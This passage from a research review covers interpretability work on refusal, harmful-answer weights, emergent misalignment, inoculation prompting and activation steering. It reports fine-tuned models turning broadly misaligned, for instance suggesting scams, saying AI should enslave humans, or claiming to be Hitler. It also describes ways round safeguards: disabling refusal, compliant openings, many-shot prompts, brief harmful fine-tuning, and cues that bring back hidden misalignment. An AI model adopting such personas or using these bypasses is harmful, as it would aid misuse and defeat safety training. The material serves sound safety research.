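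### What a probe can read and what a model does

The withheld A/B answers illustrate a common gap between what a probe can read in a model's activations and what the model does. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a task in which a model never told a rival the truth, even though a linear probe could read it perfectly. Adding the probe's direction to the activations at small strengths, up to 8.6% of their typical size, had no consistent effect on the answers.

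Some of the information a probe detects also affects behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks activations into features and separates those that only the probe relies on from shared features, which the model's output is also sensitive to. Ablating the shared features changed the model's output substantially more often than ablating the same number of probe-only or random features. A successful probe therefore shows that information is present, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

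The kind of information a probe recovers also matters. Qwen2.5-7B refused 99% of openly harmful requests, and the best probe that Liu and colleagues trained identified which of ten categories of harm a request belonged to 60% of the time. This shows that the model still represents the topic when it refuses, but not that it has worked out an answer.

### Models told not to mention something

Users and developers often tell models to avoid a word or subject. These instructions name what the model should avoid, so several researchers have looked for an equivalent of the "white bear" effect from psychology, in which people told not to think of a white bear think of it more.

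In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", with or without an instruction not to mention white bears. They trained probes to score, from 0 to 1, how clearly the activations represented each of 17 concepts. Averaged over all tokens, the instruction raised the score by up to 0.632 (Cohen's *d*, the difference in standard deviations, was 2.11). A large rise is unsurprising because this average includes the tokens that name the concept. At the last token alone, the rise was at most 0.278 (*d* = 0.72) and shrank in deeper layers.

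The model never used the forbidden words when told to avoid them, but used them 10% of the time when the prompt did not mention the concept. Its text still moved slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept, by 0.012 on a similarity score (*d* = 0.23). When told to avoid mentioning self-harm, for example, it often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care. Overall, the concept stayed active under the ban. It was less readable than when the prompt asked for it, but more readable than when the prompt left it out. The experiment is correlational, so it does not show that the remaining representation caused the drift in meaning.

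Newer models may keep such a representation from reaching the output. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude models were told to write a sentence without thinking about an unrelated word. Most still represented the word more strongly than baseline. The representation faded to baseline by the final layer in Claude Opus 4.1, but not in the Claude 3 models.

Telling a model to hide an answer can also make its text depend on that answer more. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model a question and its answer and asked for the reasoning that connects them. A strong instruction not to reveal the answer reduced the overlap in wording with the answer by 3.3%, but raised by 10.9% a measure of how much seeing the answer narrowed the model's choice of each next token.

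There is weaker evidence that banning a word makes that word more likely. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found this rebound in most of nine open models, but hardly any in GPT-OSS-20B. They compared the word's probability soon after the ban with its probability after a long stretch of other text, so some of the rebound may come from the model having just read the word. They also measured only the word's probability, not how often the models wrote it. They disabled attention heads one at a time and found that 29.7% suppressed the forbidden word and 26.7% promoted it.

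Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, counted actual violations in Qwen2.5-7B, the main model in the A/B experiments. The 2,500 prompts each called for one obvious word, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and told the model not to use it. If *P*₀ is the probability of that word without the ban, the chance of a violation roughly follows

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(2.95 − 2.76*P*₀))

This gives about 6% for *P*₀ = 0.1 and 39% for *P*₀ = 0.9. The same instruction therefore works well for words the model was unlikely to use and poorly for words it strongly favoured, which limits how widely this kind of suppression works. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, so rebound occurs, but most failures came from suppression that was too weak.

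Rana also patched activations at the last position from the run without the ban into the run with it. In cases where the ban had worked, patching any of the first 18 layers had almost no effect, while patching the second-to-last layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24 on average. The suppression appears at that position only near the end of the model, and patching that one position can undo much of it, as in the A/B experiments.

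Instructions can still work better than steering a model's activations. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani et al., 2026) tested models on the Italian version of Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using five related ones. With no ban, Gemma-3-4B produced a valid description for 34.0% of the cards. Telling it which words to avoid raised this to 91.2%, and preventing it from outputting the forbidden tokens raised it to 98.5%. Steering its activations away from the forbidden concepts, without listing the words, raised it to only 55.7%. GPT-OSS-20B followed the instruction on 97.4% of cards when it could reason first and 72.2% when it could not.

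## The weights that produce harmful responses are shared across kinds of harm

The experiments on refusal show how a model declines a harmful request, but not how it writes a harmful answer. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B use to write such answers. Removing the weights used for one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced harmful answers about others, such as hate speech. This is the strongest evidence so far that an elicitation mechanism can generalize broadly.

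### Scoring individual weights

Orgad and colleagues first disabled each model's refusals and collected its answers to 412 requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful prompts. They then scored every weight *W* by its contribution to those answers:

score = *W* × *g*

Here *g* is the gradient of the loss, or how much the loss changes per unit increase in *W*. The loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the harmful answer, so a higher loss means the harmful answer is less likely.

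A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1. Setting the weight to zero lowers it by 0.5 and changes the loss by about −0.5 × −0.2 = +0.1, so the harmful answer becomes about 10% less likely. If the gradient were +0.2, the score would be +0.1, and removing the weight would make the harmful answer more likely. Weights with negative scores are thus elicitation mechanisms for harmful answers, and weights with positive scores are suppression mechanisms. Earlier pruning methods mostly ignored the sign, so they didn't distinguish between the two.

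Many weights that help produce harmful answers also help produce ordinary ones. To protect these, Orgad and colleagues scored the weights again on 412 ordinary instructions, this time ignoring the sign, and spared those that mattered most. In Llama, they took the top 0.004% of weights for harmful answers, excluded any that were also in the top 0.07% for ordinary ones, and pruned the rest by setting them to zero. Across the three models, this removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, which would be 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

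### How much harmful output remains

Orgad and colleagues tested the pruned models on five categories of request from a different dataset, HEx-PHI. A classifier rated each response from 0 to 1 for both compliance and useful detail, so a vague answer scores low even if it isn't a refusal. The models normally refuse such requests, so the tests bypassed refusal in several ways. One test began the model's reply with a compliant opening, and a harder one also disabled refusal inside the model.

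With only the compliant opening, the average score fell from 0.55 to 0.04 in Llama and from 0.17 to 0 in Qwen2.5-14B. The pruned models mostly went back to refusing partway through the reply. In the harder test, Llama's score fell by about half, from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 (14B) and 0.46 (32B). Much of the drop in the easier test therefore came from stronger refusals, but pruning also weakened the models' ability to write harmful answers.

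When a pruned model could not refuse, it often produced repetitive or meaningless text. Orgad (2026) said in a talk that this is why the 14B Qwen model scored lower than the 32B model. The 14B model answered harmful requests with gibberish, while the 32B model stayed more coherent. As in the memorization experiments, removing one output did not make the model produce a sensible alternative.

General damage is an unlikely explanation for the drop in harmful answers, because the models remained coherent on other subjects. Pruning lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in Qwen2.5-14B. Pruning the same number of random weights of similar size changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. This is a weak control, since hardly any single weight matters in a model this large. A stricter control kept the top-ranked weights and pruned the next group in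 the ranking. This also reduced harmful answers, but by less, and the difference grew in the harder tests.

Pruning shows that these weights are necessary for much of the behaviour, not that they are sufficient. Orgad and colleagues note that keeping only these weights and zeroing all the others would destroy the model. They did not try to make harmful answers more common by strengthening the weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether that would work.

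### Transfer between kinds of harm

Orgad and colleagues measured reach by pruning the weights they found for one category of harm and testing the model on another. They excluded requests that belong to both categories. For example, when they pruned with malware requests and tested on privacy violations, they left out requests for malware that steals personal data. They used the harder test, with refusal disabled, so the results do not simply reflect more refusals.

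In all three models, pruning the weights identified from one category of harmful requests substantially reduced harmful answers in the others, for almost every pair of categories. Weights identified from malware requests also contributed to hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. Some pairs were not compared because, as Orgad said in the talk, some categories had too few requests left after the overlapping ones were removed.

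Orgad and colleagues also measured how much the sets of pruned weights overlapped, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of 100 weights with 50 in common would score 50/150, or 0.33. The sets for different harm categories overlapped substantially, while the sets for a harm category and for trivia questions had almost nothing in common. Trivia answers tend to be much shorter than harmful instructions, so format could explain part of this difference. Sparing the weights that matter for ordinary instructions should reduce this problem, but a comparison with long, harmless instructions would be a better test.

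The pruning also worked in languages other than English. Orgad and colleagues translated the test requests into nine languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and in some tests added an instruction designed to bypass refusal. With that instruction, pruning lowered the average score from 0.238 to 0.001 in Llama and from 0.337 to 0.002 in Qwen2.5-32B. But the models could still refuse in these tests, and pruning makes refusals more common, so the results don't show that the models use the same weights to write harmful answers in every language.

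Llama's results were less robust when the prompt contained many examples of harmful exchanges. With four examples, the pruned model scored 0.004 and the original scored 0.133. With 16, the pruned model scored 0.245, slightly above the original's 0.218. With 256, the pruned model scored 0.239 and the original scored 0.425. Examples in the prompt can therefore bring back some harmful answers without changing the weights. Both pruned Qwen models stayed below 0.05 however many examples the prompt contained.

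In Llama, pruning also generalized less well to new requests than results on easier tests suggest. On held-out AdvBench requests, with refusal disabled, the best pruning setting that lowered trivia accuracy by at most 10 percentage points reduced harmfulness by 97%. On HEx-PHI, the chosen setting reduced it by 48%. The two settings may differ, so the change of dataset may not explain the whole gap.

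### Effects on harmless requests

Pruning the weights also changes how models respond to harmless requests that resemble the ones they learn to refuse. Orgad and colleagues tested this with ordinary questions about financial advice, a subject that also attracts harmful requests. After pruning, Llama's refusals rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models rarely refused, but the 14B model apologised before answering 73% of the questions and the 32B model 46%, which neither had done before pruning.

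Some of the pruned weights must therefore make refusal less likely. A weight can raise the chance of a harmful answer either by helping to generate it or by reducing the chance of a refusal. The score does not distinguish between the two, so the tests with refusal disabled are the most informative.

To test whether their method could isolate any ability they chose, Orgad and colleagues repeated it with 1,000 trivia questions in place of harmful requests. As pruning made the models worse at trivia, harmful answers declined roughly in proportion, so the method could not separate factual knowledge from the rest of the model in the same way. This supports the view that harmful answers depend on an unusually distinct set of weights. But detailed harmful answers require facts, so we should expect some decline, and other abilities may be just as separable.

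### How the weights become separable during training

Safety training seems to make these weights easier to separate from the rest. Pruning that lowered trivia accuracy by at most 5 points reduced harmful answers by 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B before instruction and safety training, and by 92.2% in the version with that training.

The successive versions of OLMo-3-7B show the change in more detail. The table gives the largest reduction in harmful answers that pruning achieved while lowering trivia accuracy by at most 10 points. Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal only in the last three versions.

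| Stage of training | Reduction, refusal not disabled | Reduction, refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 47.1% | |
| Mid-training | 54.7% | |
| Training on long texts | 77.6% | |
| Training on example responses | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Training on preferred responses | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After training on example responses, pruning worked mainly by strengthening refusal, and most of its effect disappeared when the model couldn't refuse. Pruning worked even without refusal after training on preferences, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Orgad and colleagues suggest that safety training first teaches the model to refuse, then concentrates the production of harmful answers in fewer, more separable weights.

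The size of that second step depends on how much damage to the model one accepts. Before pruning, these OLMo versions answer only 43% to 45% of the trivia questions correctly, so a 10-point loss is more than a fifth of their accuracy. With a limit of 5 points, the reductions for the last three stages were 38.5%, 83.1% and 72.8%. An earlier analysis by Orgad and colleagues set the limit at 10% of each model's accuracy, or about 4.5 points, and found reductions of only 29.2%, 36.6% and 29.3%. Most of the apparent difference between the stages therefore depends on a small change in the limit. The evidence of separability is firmer in the main models. With refusal disabled and a 5-point limit, pruning achieved reductions of 82% in Llama, 95% in Qwen2.5-14B and 91% in Qwen2.5-32B.

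The effect of safety training is also hard to separate from that of training in general, since each successive OLMo version has had more of both. Mistral-7B-Instruct offers a partial check because it learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training. With refusal disabled and a limit of 10 points, pruning reduced its harmful answers by only 39.7%, so instruction training alone does not seem to be enough. Model size also matters. Among Qwen2.5 models, Orgad and colleagues could not separate harmful answers from general ability at 1.5 billion weights, could do so with a significant loss of general ability at 7 billion, and did best at 14 and 32 billion.

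### Producing, refusing and recognising harm

Pruning the weights for either harmful answers or refusal left the other intact. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation and use it as evidence that two abilities rely on different parts of the brain. Pruning the weights for harmful answers raised Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests from 85% to 99%. Pruning the weights for refusal lowered the rate to 6%, and the model's answers scored 0.73 for harmfulness. In Qwen2.5-14B, pruning the refusal weights lowered the rate from 100% to 4%.

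To remove refusal, Orgad and colleagues reused the scores from the harmful answers but pruned the weights with the most positive scores. This comes close to a fair comparison of suppression with elicitation, because both use the same behaviour, data and formula. They identified both sets of weights using AdvBench, and pruning each set also worked on HEx-PHI, so both generalized to a new set of harmful requests. But they tested transfer between categories only for the weights that support harmful answers. Repeating that test with the suppressing weights would show directly which kind transfers more widely.

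Models can also lose much of their ability to write harmful answers and still recognise harm. Pruned models refused almost every request to explain why something was harmful, so Orgad and colleagues started the explanation for them. A judge model's average rating of the explanations, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.6 to 4.2 for Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 for Qwen2.5-14B. Both models still labelled at least 90% of harmful requests correctly, but they wrongly labelled more harmless requests as harmful. The share of harmless requests mislabelled rose from 2% to 32% for Llama and from zero to 8% for Qwen.

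Orgad and colleagues then tested whether either ability depends on a few neighbouring layers. They pruned the selected weights only within a range of layers and looked for the smallest range that matched the effect of pruning them throughout the model. For refusal, five to seven consecutive layers were enough, or 11% to 16% of each model's layers. In Llama, these were layers 11 to 15 of 32, counting from zero.

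Harmful answers had no such bottleneck. In Llama, the best range covering half the layers matched the full effect, but the best quarter that the search found lowered the score only from 0.67 to 0.61. In the Qwen models, even half the layers were not enough. A few weights can therefore be essential to a behaviour even when they are spread across many layers, which would make them hard to find by examining one layer at a time.

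The two searches are not entirely comparable, because Orgad and colleagues searched for refusal with an older method, from Boyi Wei and colleagues (2024), that prunes about 2,600 times as many weights as their own. Pruning refusal weights in five layers could therefore remove far more weights than pruning those for harmful answers across the whole model. A search using their own smaller set of refusal weights would show whether refusal is really more concentrated.

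### Evidence for late layers

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, reached a different conclusion about location. They studied six Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion weights and traced harmful content mainly to MLP blocks in the late layers. They patched activations from harmless prompts into nearly identical harmful ones and measured how far this moved the next-token probabilities towards those of the harmless run:

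effect = (distance before patching) − (distance after patching)

If the distance falls from 1.20 to 1.05, the effect is 0.15, about the size of the largest effects found in the late MLP blocks of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Attention blocks mostly had effects close to zero.

This measure covers only the first token of the response. Models often refuse a harmful prompt but answer its harmless counterpart, so a patch that makes the first-token probabilities more alike may only turn a refusal into compliance. Orgad and colleagues instead scored weights on whole harmful answers and tested those weights with refusal disabled. So late MLP blocks could strongly influence how a response begins while the weights needed to write the rest are spread through the model.

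Ganguli and Moraffah's layer results are also puzzling. They say they replaced all of a layer's hidden states with those from the harmless run. If the prompts are the same length, every later layer should then compute exactly what it did in the harmless run, so patching any layer should have a large effect. But they report almost no effect in the middle layers, which suggests that the patches changed less than they describe. Their study is therefore weak evidence against the more scattered picture.

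### Fine-tuning after pruning

Pruning reduces harmful responses across kinds of harm, but Orgad and colleagues largely restored them by fine-tuning the pruned models on 30 harmful requests with answers. The models had evidently kept the relevant knowledge. In the talk, Orgad described the recovery as almost complete when the test also supplied the opening of a compliant answer.

Some of the recovered answers had the numbered steps and vocabulary of a harmful answer but lacked the details that would make it work. A second judge model rated how much each answer would help a malicious user, from 1 to 10. Fine-tuned models without pruning had a median rating of 9, and pruned models received low ratings more often. Thirty examples is a small amount of training, so a longer attack might restore more. The fine-tuning could also change the pruned weights, and Orgad and colleagues did not test whether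 holding those weights at zero would slow the recovery.

Fine-tuning that did not specifically teach harmful compliance undid less of the pruning's effect, but the amount varied widely between models. After both versions of Llama had this fine-tuning, the pruned one scored 88% lower for harmfulness than the unpruned one. The difference was 59% for Qwen2.5-14B and 32% for Qwen2.5-32B.

### Weights behind emergent misalignment

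Orgad and colleagues used the same method on emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, and used the copy's answers to score the weights. They pruned the highest-scoring weights from the original model before fine-tuning it on the bad advice.

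The pruned models learned to give the bad advice as well as unpruned ones did, but their bad behaviour spread less to other subjects. When asked how to make a quick buck, an unpruned Qwen2.5-14B trained on the sports advice suggested a scam, while the pruned version suggested buying goods cheaply and reselling them. In most cases, pruning weights found using one subject also reduced the spread after fine-tuning on another, while pruning random weights did not. Pruning sometimes made the models worse at other tasks. For example, Qwen2.5-14B became significantly worse at coding when the pruned weights were found using the sports advice.

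This effect survived fine-tuning, unlike much of the effect on harmful answers, but the training differed in the two cases. Here it rewarded bad advice on one subject and did not directly reward bad behaviour on others, whereas the 30 harmful examples trained the behaviour that pruning had removed. A fair test of durability would be to fine-tune the pruned models on broadly misaligned answers.

The weights that lead a model to volunteer bad advice, as in emergent misalignment, seem to be largely different from those it uses to comply with harmful requests, though each set is shared across subjects. An earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, proposed that emergent misalignment occurs because harmful abilities are concentrated in a few weights, so narrow training that engages them affects behaviour everywhere. But when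 Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights for harmful answers and then fine-tuned on bad advice, misalignment fell only occasionally, and by much less than when they pruned the weights found from the bad advice itself.

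## Inducing and blocking traits by steering and fine-tuning

Pruning a model before fine-tuning limited emergent misalignment, but that experiment only tested blocking a trait. Other researchers have used a single tool both to induce a trait, such as malice or flattery, and to block the model from acquiring it. Some of these tools can do both. When a tool can do only one, it is usually blocking, though blocked traits often return under particular prompts.

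### Broad misalignment from narrow training

Researchers first reported emergent misalignment in 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each answered with code that contained an unmentioned security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to these questions. Among other fine-tuned models, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

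Training on the same flawed code did not have this effect when the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the answers as well as their content. Models trained on insecure code still refused openly harmful requests, and models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. This fits the evidence from pruning that volunteering bad advice and complying with harmful requests depend on largely different weights.

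Few interventions elicit a behaviour across so many subjects from such narrow data, but the effect depends on context. Misaligned answers became more common when questions asked for a reply formatted as a Python string, like the training examples.

### Persona directions

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a likely cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice. They tested 1,000 of these features by steering and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters.

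Adding this feature's direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The model probably learned such characters from its initial training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers of any kind then makes the character more active and changes the model's answers on every subject. The feature is an elicitation mechanism for misalignment, and subtracting it worked across models fine-tuned on different subjects, which is further evidence that an elicitation mechanism can generalize broadly.

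Fine-tuning on narrow data also reduced broad misalignment. Training the insecure-code model on correct code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. Removing the trait took far less data than the 6,000 examples that installed it, perhaps because GPT-4o only had to return to its earlier behaviour. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on correct code, so the broad misalignment faded more completely than the habit of writing insecure code.

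*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated the search in four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, adding the best single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% for fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the best feature did so only 16% of the time. Random features almost never produced coherent misalignment.

Researchers tried to remove misalignment by either subtracting the features that induce it or strengthening features that fine-tuning had weakened. The weakened features are suppression mechanisms, including one for claims about being an assistant and one for polite uncertainty. Strengthening one such feature reduced misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7% in a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, and from 20.7% to 2.5% in a Qwen model. The effect usually carried over to models trained on bad legal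 or security advice, though it was harder to achieve with security advice.

These reductions are about 90% of what was possible, a larger share than induction achieved in any model. But the comparison favours suppression, because an answer counts as misaligned only if it is coherent, so an intervention can lower the rate by making the text less coherent. How strongly a feature induced misalignment also did not predict how strongly it suppressed it. The features that induced the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it across subjects.

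### Blocking a trait during training

Inoculation prompting blocks a trait by asking for it in the training prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on examples of insecure code, each preceded by the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." When tested without the instruction, the model still wrote insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. The same method can separate two traits that always occur together in the training data. When every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, adding an instruction to answer in Spanish during training led the model to learn to write in capitals while still answering in English.

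Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the training answers less surprising, so training changes the model less. Suppose a model gives the next token of a malicious answer a probability of 1%. Training pushes that token's logit up in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability, so the factor is 0.99. If the prompt raises the probability to 50%, the factor falls to 0.5. The prompt has to describe the behaviour to have this effect. A prompt that closely resembled an effective one but didn't mention the flaws in the code did not work.

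Preventative steering uses a vector for the same purpose. During fine-tuning, the experimenter uses activation addition to push the model along the unwanted trait's direction, then stops steering when training ends. The direction is the mean activation on responses that show the trait minus the mean activation on responses that show its opposite.

A simplified example shows how inoculation prompting and steering can differ. Suppose the training answers correspond to a position of 5 along the trait's direction, and the model starts at 1. Ordinary fine-tuning moves it up by 4. If an inoculation prompt raises the model to 5, training has nothing to change. Steering that adds 6 puts the model at 7, so training pushes it down by 2, and it ends at −1 once the steering vector is removed. If the model has the trait from the beginning and starts at 5, the prompt again leaves training nothing to change,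 while steering puts the model at 11 and training pushes it down by 6.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found roughly this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on malicious answers, and a judge model scored the result for "evil" from 0 to 100.

| | No defence | Inoculation prompts | Preventative steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score after training on moderately evil answers | 34.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
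| Score after training on intensely evil answers | 91.7 | 31.6 | 33.3 |
| Change in a model that was already evil, compared with no defence | | −0.7 | −61.0 |

The result in the last row depends partly on the choice of prompts. Grant and colleagues drew prompts from a set of three. A single fixed prompt worked better, though still much less well than steering. Their measurements of the training signal also match the example. Without a defence, training pushed activations further along the trait's direction. Steering reversed that push, and inoculation brought it close to zero. But deleting this part of the signal weakened but did not remove the protection from steering, and it left the protection from inoculation intact, so the example explains only part of what happens.

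Blocking a trait in this way requires the right direction. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the evil score, and a vector for flattery left 95%. By contrast, almost any large disturbance can remove an answer from a running model. The blocking was not very selective. When the evil training answers were also in capitals, the undefended model wrote 99% of its text in capitals, compared with about half for each defended model. Stronger versions of the blocking stopped nearly all of the evil trait but also prevented the model from learning to write in capitals.

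### The same methods in reverse

Both methods can be reversed to strengthen a trait. Reversed steering subtracts the trait's direction during training, so the model has to learn more of the trait to fit the data. A reversed prompt tells the model not to show the trait. A 2026 comparison tested both versions of each method on flattery in a mathematics task, misalignment from training on obvious lies, misalignment from training on reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), and a choice between languages.

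The normal versions completely blocked emergent misalignment in both settings where it was tested. The reversed versions were less reliable. After training on lies, neither reversed steering nor reversed prompting increased misalignment. After training on reward hacking, reversed steering increased misalignment but reversed prompting did not. The results for flattery were similar. In a language task with equal amounts of Spanish, French and German training data, subtracting the Spanish vector sharply increased the use of Spanish, but prompting the model never to speak Spanish reduced it.

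A prompt that forbids a trait also names it, which may keep the trait active in the model, as happened with forbidden concepts in the white bear experiments. That would explain why reversed prompts act like weak inoculation. If so, their failure comes from how models process instructions and is not evidence that traits are harder to strengthen than to block.

The misalignment results are also statistically weak. A critic noted that without any defence, only 1.4% of answers were misaligned after training on reward hacking and 2.6% after training on lies, so complete blocking lowers the rates by only 1.4 and 2.6 percentage points. The test used the same eight questions as the original work on emergent misalignment, and sampling more answers to each question does not make up for so few questions. The critic added that the misalignment rate in the original work had dropped by about two thirds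 on newly written questions, and asked whether the results for the reversed methods were statistically significant.

Low starting rates also make blocking look easier than strengthening, because the trait has far less room to fall than to rise. The language task avoids this problem because each language made up a third of the training data, and steering worked in both directions on that task.

### Blocked traits that return

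A model that passes the standard test can still be misaligned in other contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) tested models after three common remedies: mixing bad training data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and explaining the bad behaviour in the prompt (inoculation). It then added cues from the training data to the test questions. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri et al., 2026) ran similar tests on inoculated Qwen2.5 models. The figures are percentages of misaligned answers.

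| Remedy and model | Standard test | With cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% ordinary chat mixed with 20% insecure code, GPT-4o | Below 0.4 | 22.3 | Answer as a Python string |
| 10,000 ordinary chat examples after insecure code, GPT-4o | Near 0 | 0.4 | Answer as a Python string |
| Insecure code requested for teaching, GPT-4.1 | Near 0 | 7.1 | Mention of a class |
| Inoculation against bad advice, Qwen2.5-7B | 1.2 | 48.1 | The inoculation prompt |

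Training GPT-4o on good data afterwards left very little misalignment, so the misalignment was not durable. Mixing good data with the bad left much more. In both cases, a cue from a narrow context brought back bad behaviour on many subjects. This counts against the idea that suppression generalizes more widely than elicitation, because the remedies did not hold in every context, while the misalignment triggered by the cue still affected many subjects.

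The last row is harder to interpret because the inoculation prompt openly asks the model to be evil, so harmless prompts give better evidence. After inoculation against insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when told that it was "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on data that led it to claim to be Hitler 31% of the time in response to a certain format. Inoculating it with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character while roleplaying brought this close to zero in most training runs. When the prompt included that instruction, the rate was nearly 100%, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back. The wording of the inoculation matters a great deal, since with a different wording, only prompts that closely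 resembled the inoculation still triggered the persona.

To predict which prompts would act as triggers, Kwon and colleagues compared the model's activations just before it answered with its average activations on the inoculated training examples. In Qwen2.5-7B, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers (1 would mean identical rankings), compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts of the prompts. For a model inoculated against writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. A prompt apparently brings the trait back by putting the model in a state similar to its state during training, but the researchers did not test this by altering the activations.

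The choice of training data can reduce the problem. Training GPT-4.1 to tell obvious lies using its own answers instead of another model's lowered misalignment under the inoculation prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%. In DeepSeek-V3.1, training on data that included written reasoning lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. But the rate was still only 6.3% when the reasoning was removed from that data, so the reasoning itself accounts for only a small part of the drop. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) suggests a further change, training on a small set of clean examples under prompts that do not ask for the trait.

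### Adding and removing concepts at run time

Steering can also add or remove a trait without any training of the model itself. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained vectors for both purposes with a method called RePS. For each concept, such as terms related to apple trees, they used 72 pairs of responses to the same instructions, one with the concept and one without. Training adjusts a vector *w* so that adding it favours the response with the concept, and deleting it favours the other response. The deletion step is

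*h*′ = *h* − max(0, *h*·*w*) *w* / ‖*w*‖²

where ‖*w*‖ is the vector's length. Unlike ordinary ablation, this deletes the component along *w* only if it is positive. With *w* = (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), but (−3, 4) stays the same.

Wu and colleagues tested suppression on new instructions by subtracting multiples of the same vector. Judge models gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for the presence or absence of the concept, instruction following and fluency. The final score is their harmonic mean. For the two smaller models, the scores in the table are averages over two layers.

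| Model | Add concept, vector | Remove concept, vector | Add concept, prompt | Remove concept, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.68 | 1.07 | 0.71 | 1.40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.23 | 1.04 | 1.49 | 1.30 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.27 | 1.03 | 1.55 | 1.26 |

Removing a concept scored higher than adding one in the two smaller models, but lower in the two larger models. The pattern is the same for vectors and prompts, so it probably comes from the models or the test, not the steering method. Larger models may be better at working an odd concept into a fluent answer, but they also wrote up to 768 tokens instead of 128 and were tested on a different set of concepts, so size may not be the cause.

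Vectors did better than prompts when a user tried to override the suppression. In Gemma-3-27B, a system prompt that banned a behaviour scored 0.28 after the user told the model to ignore it, while the vector scored 0.73. A user cannot remove a vector by writing text. The larger models were more vulnerable to this attack when suppressed by a prompt, apparently because they follow users' instructions better.

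Steering installs some behaviours better than others. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried to produce 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale from 0 to 100, steering scored 90.8 for personality traits (prompting scored 87.9) and 71.3 for misaligned behaviours (prompting 69.4), but only 51.4 for imitating public figures such as Marie Curie (prompting 89.1). A single direction can apparently strengthen a general tendency but cannot supply the facts and manner of a particular person. That may be why persona directions induce misalignment so readily. Steering also produced less coherent text, with an average coherence score of 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting.

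A steering method that works in one model may fail in another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found no improvement in many of them. One method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by comparing the model's final prediction with one from an earlier layer. On a test of truthfulness, it raised the accuracy of the original Llama 7B from 26% to 32%, made no difference to Llama 3 8B, and lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%. All three methods are meant to produce a behaviour, so the study gives no evidence on whether methods for blocking one would transfer better between models.

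### Teaching reasons for good behaviour

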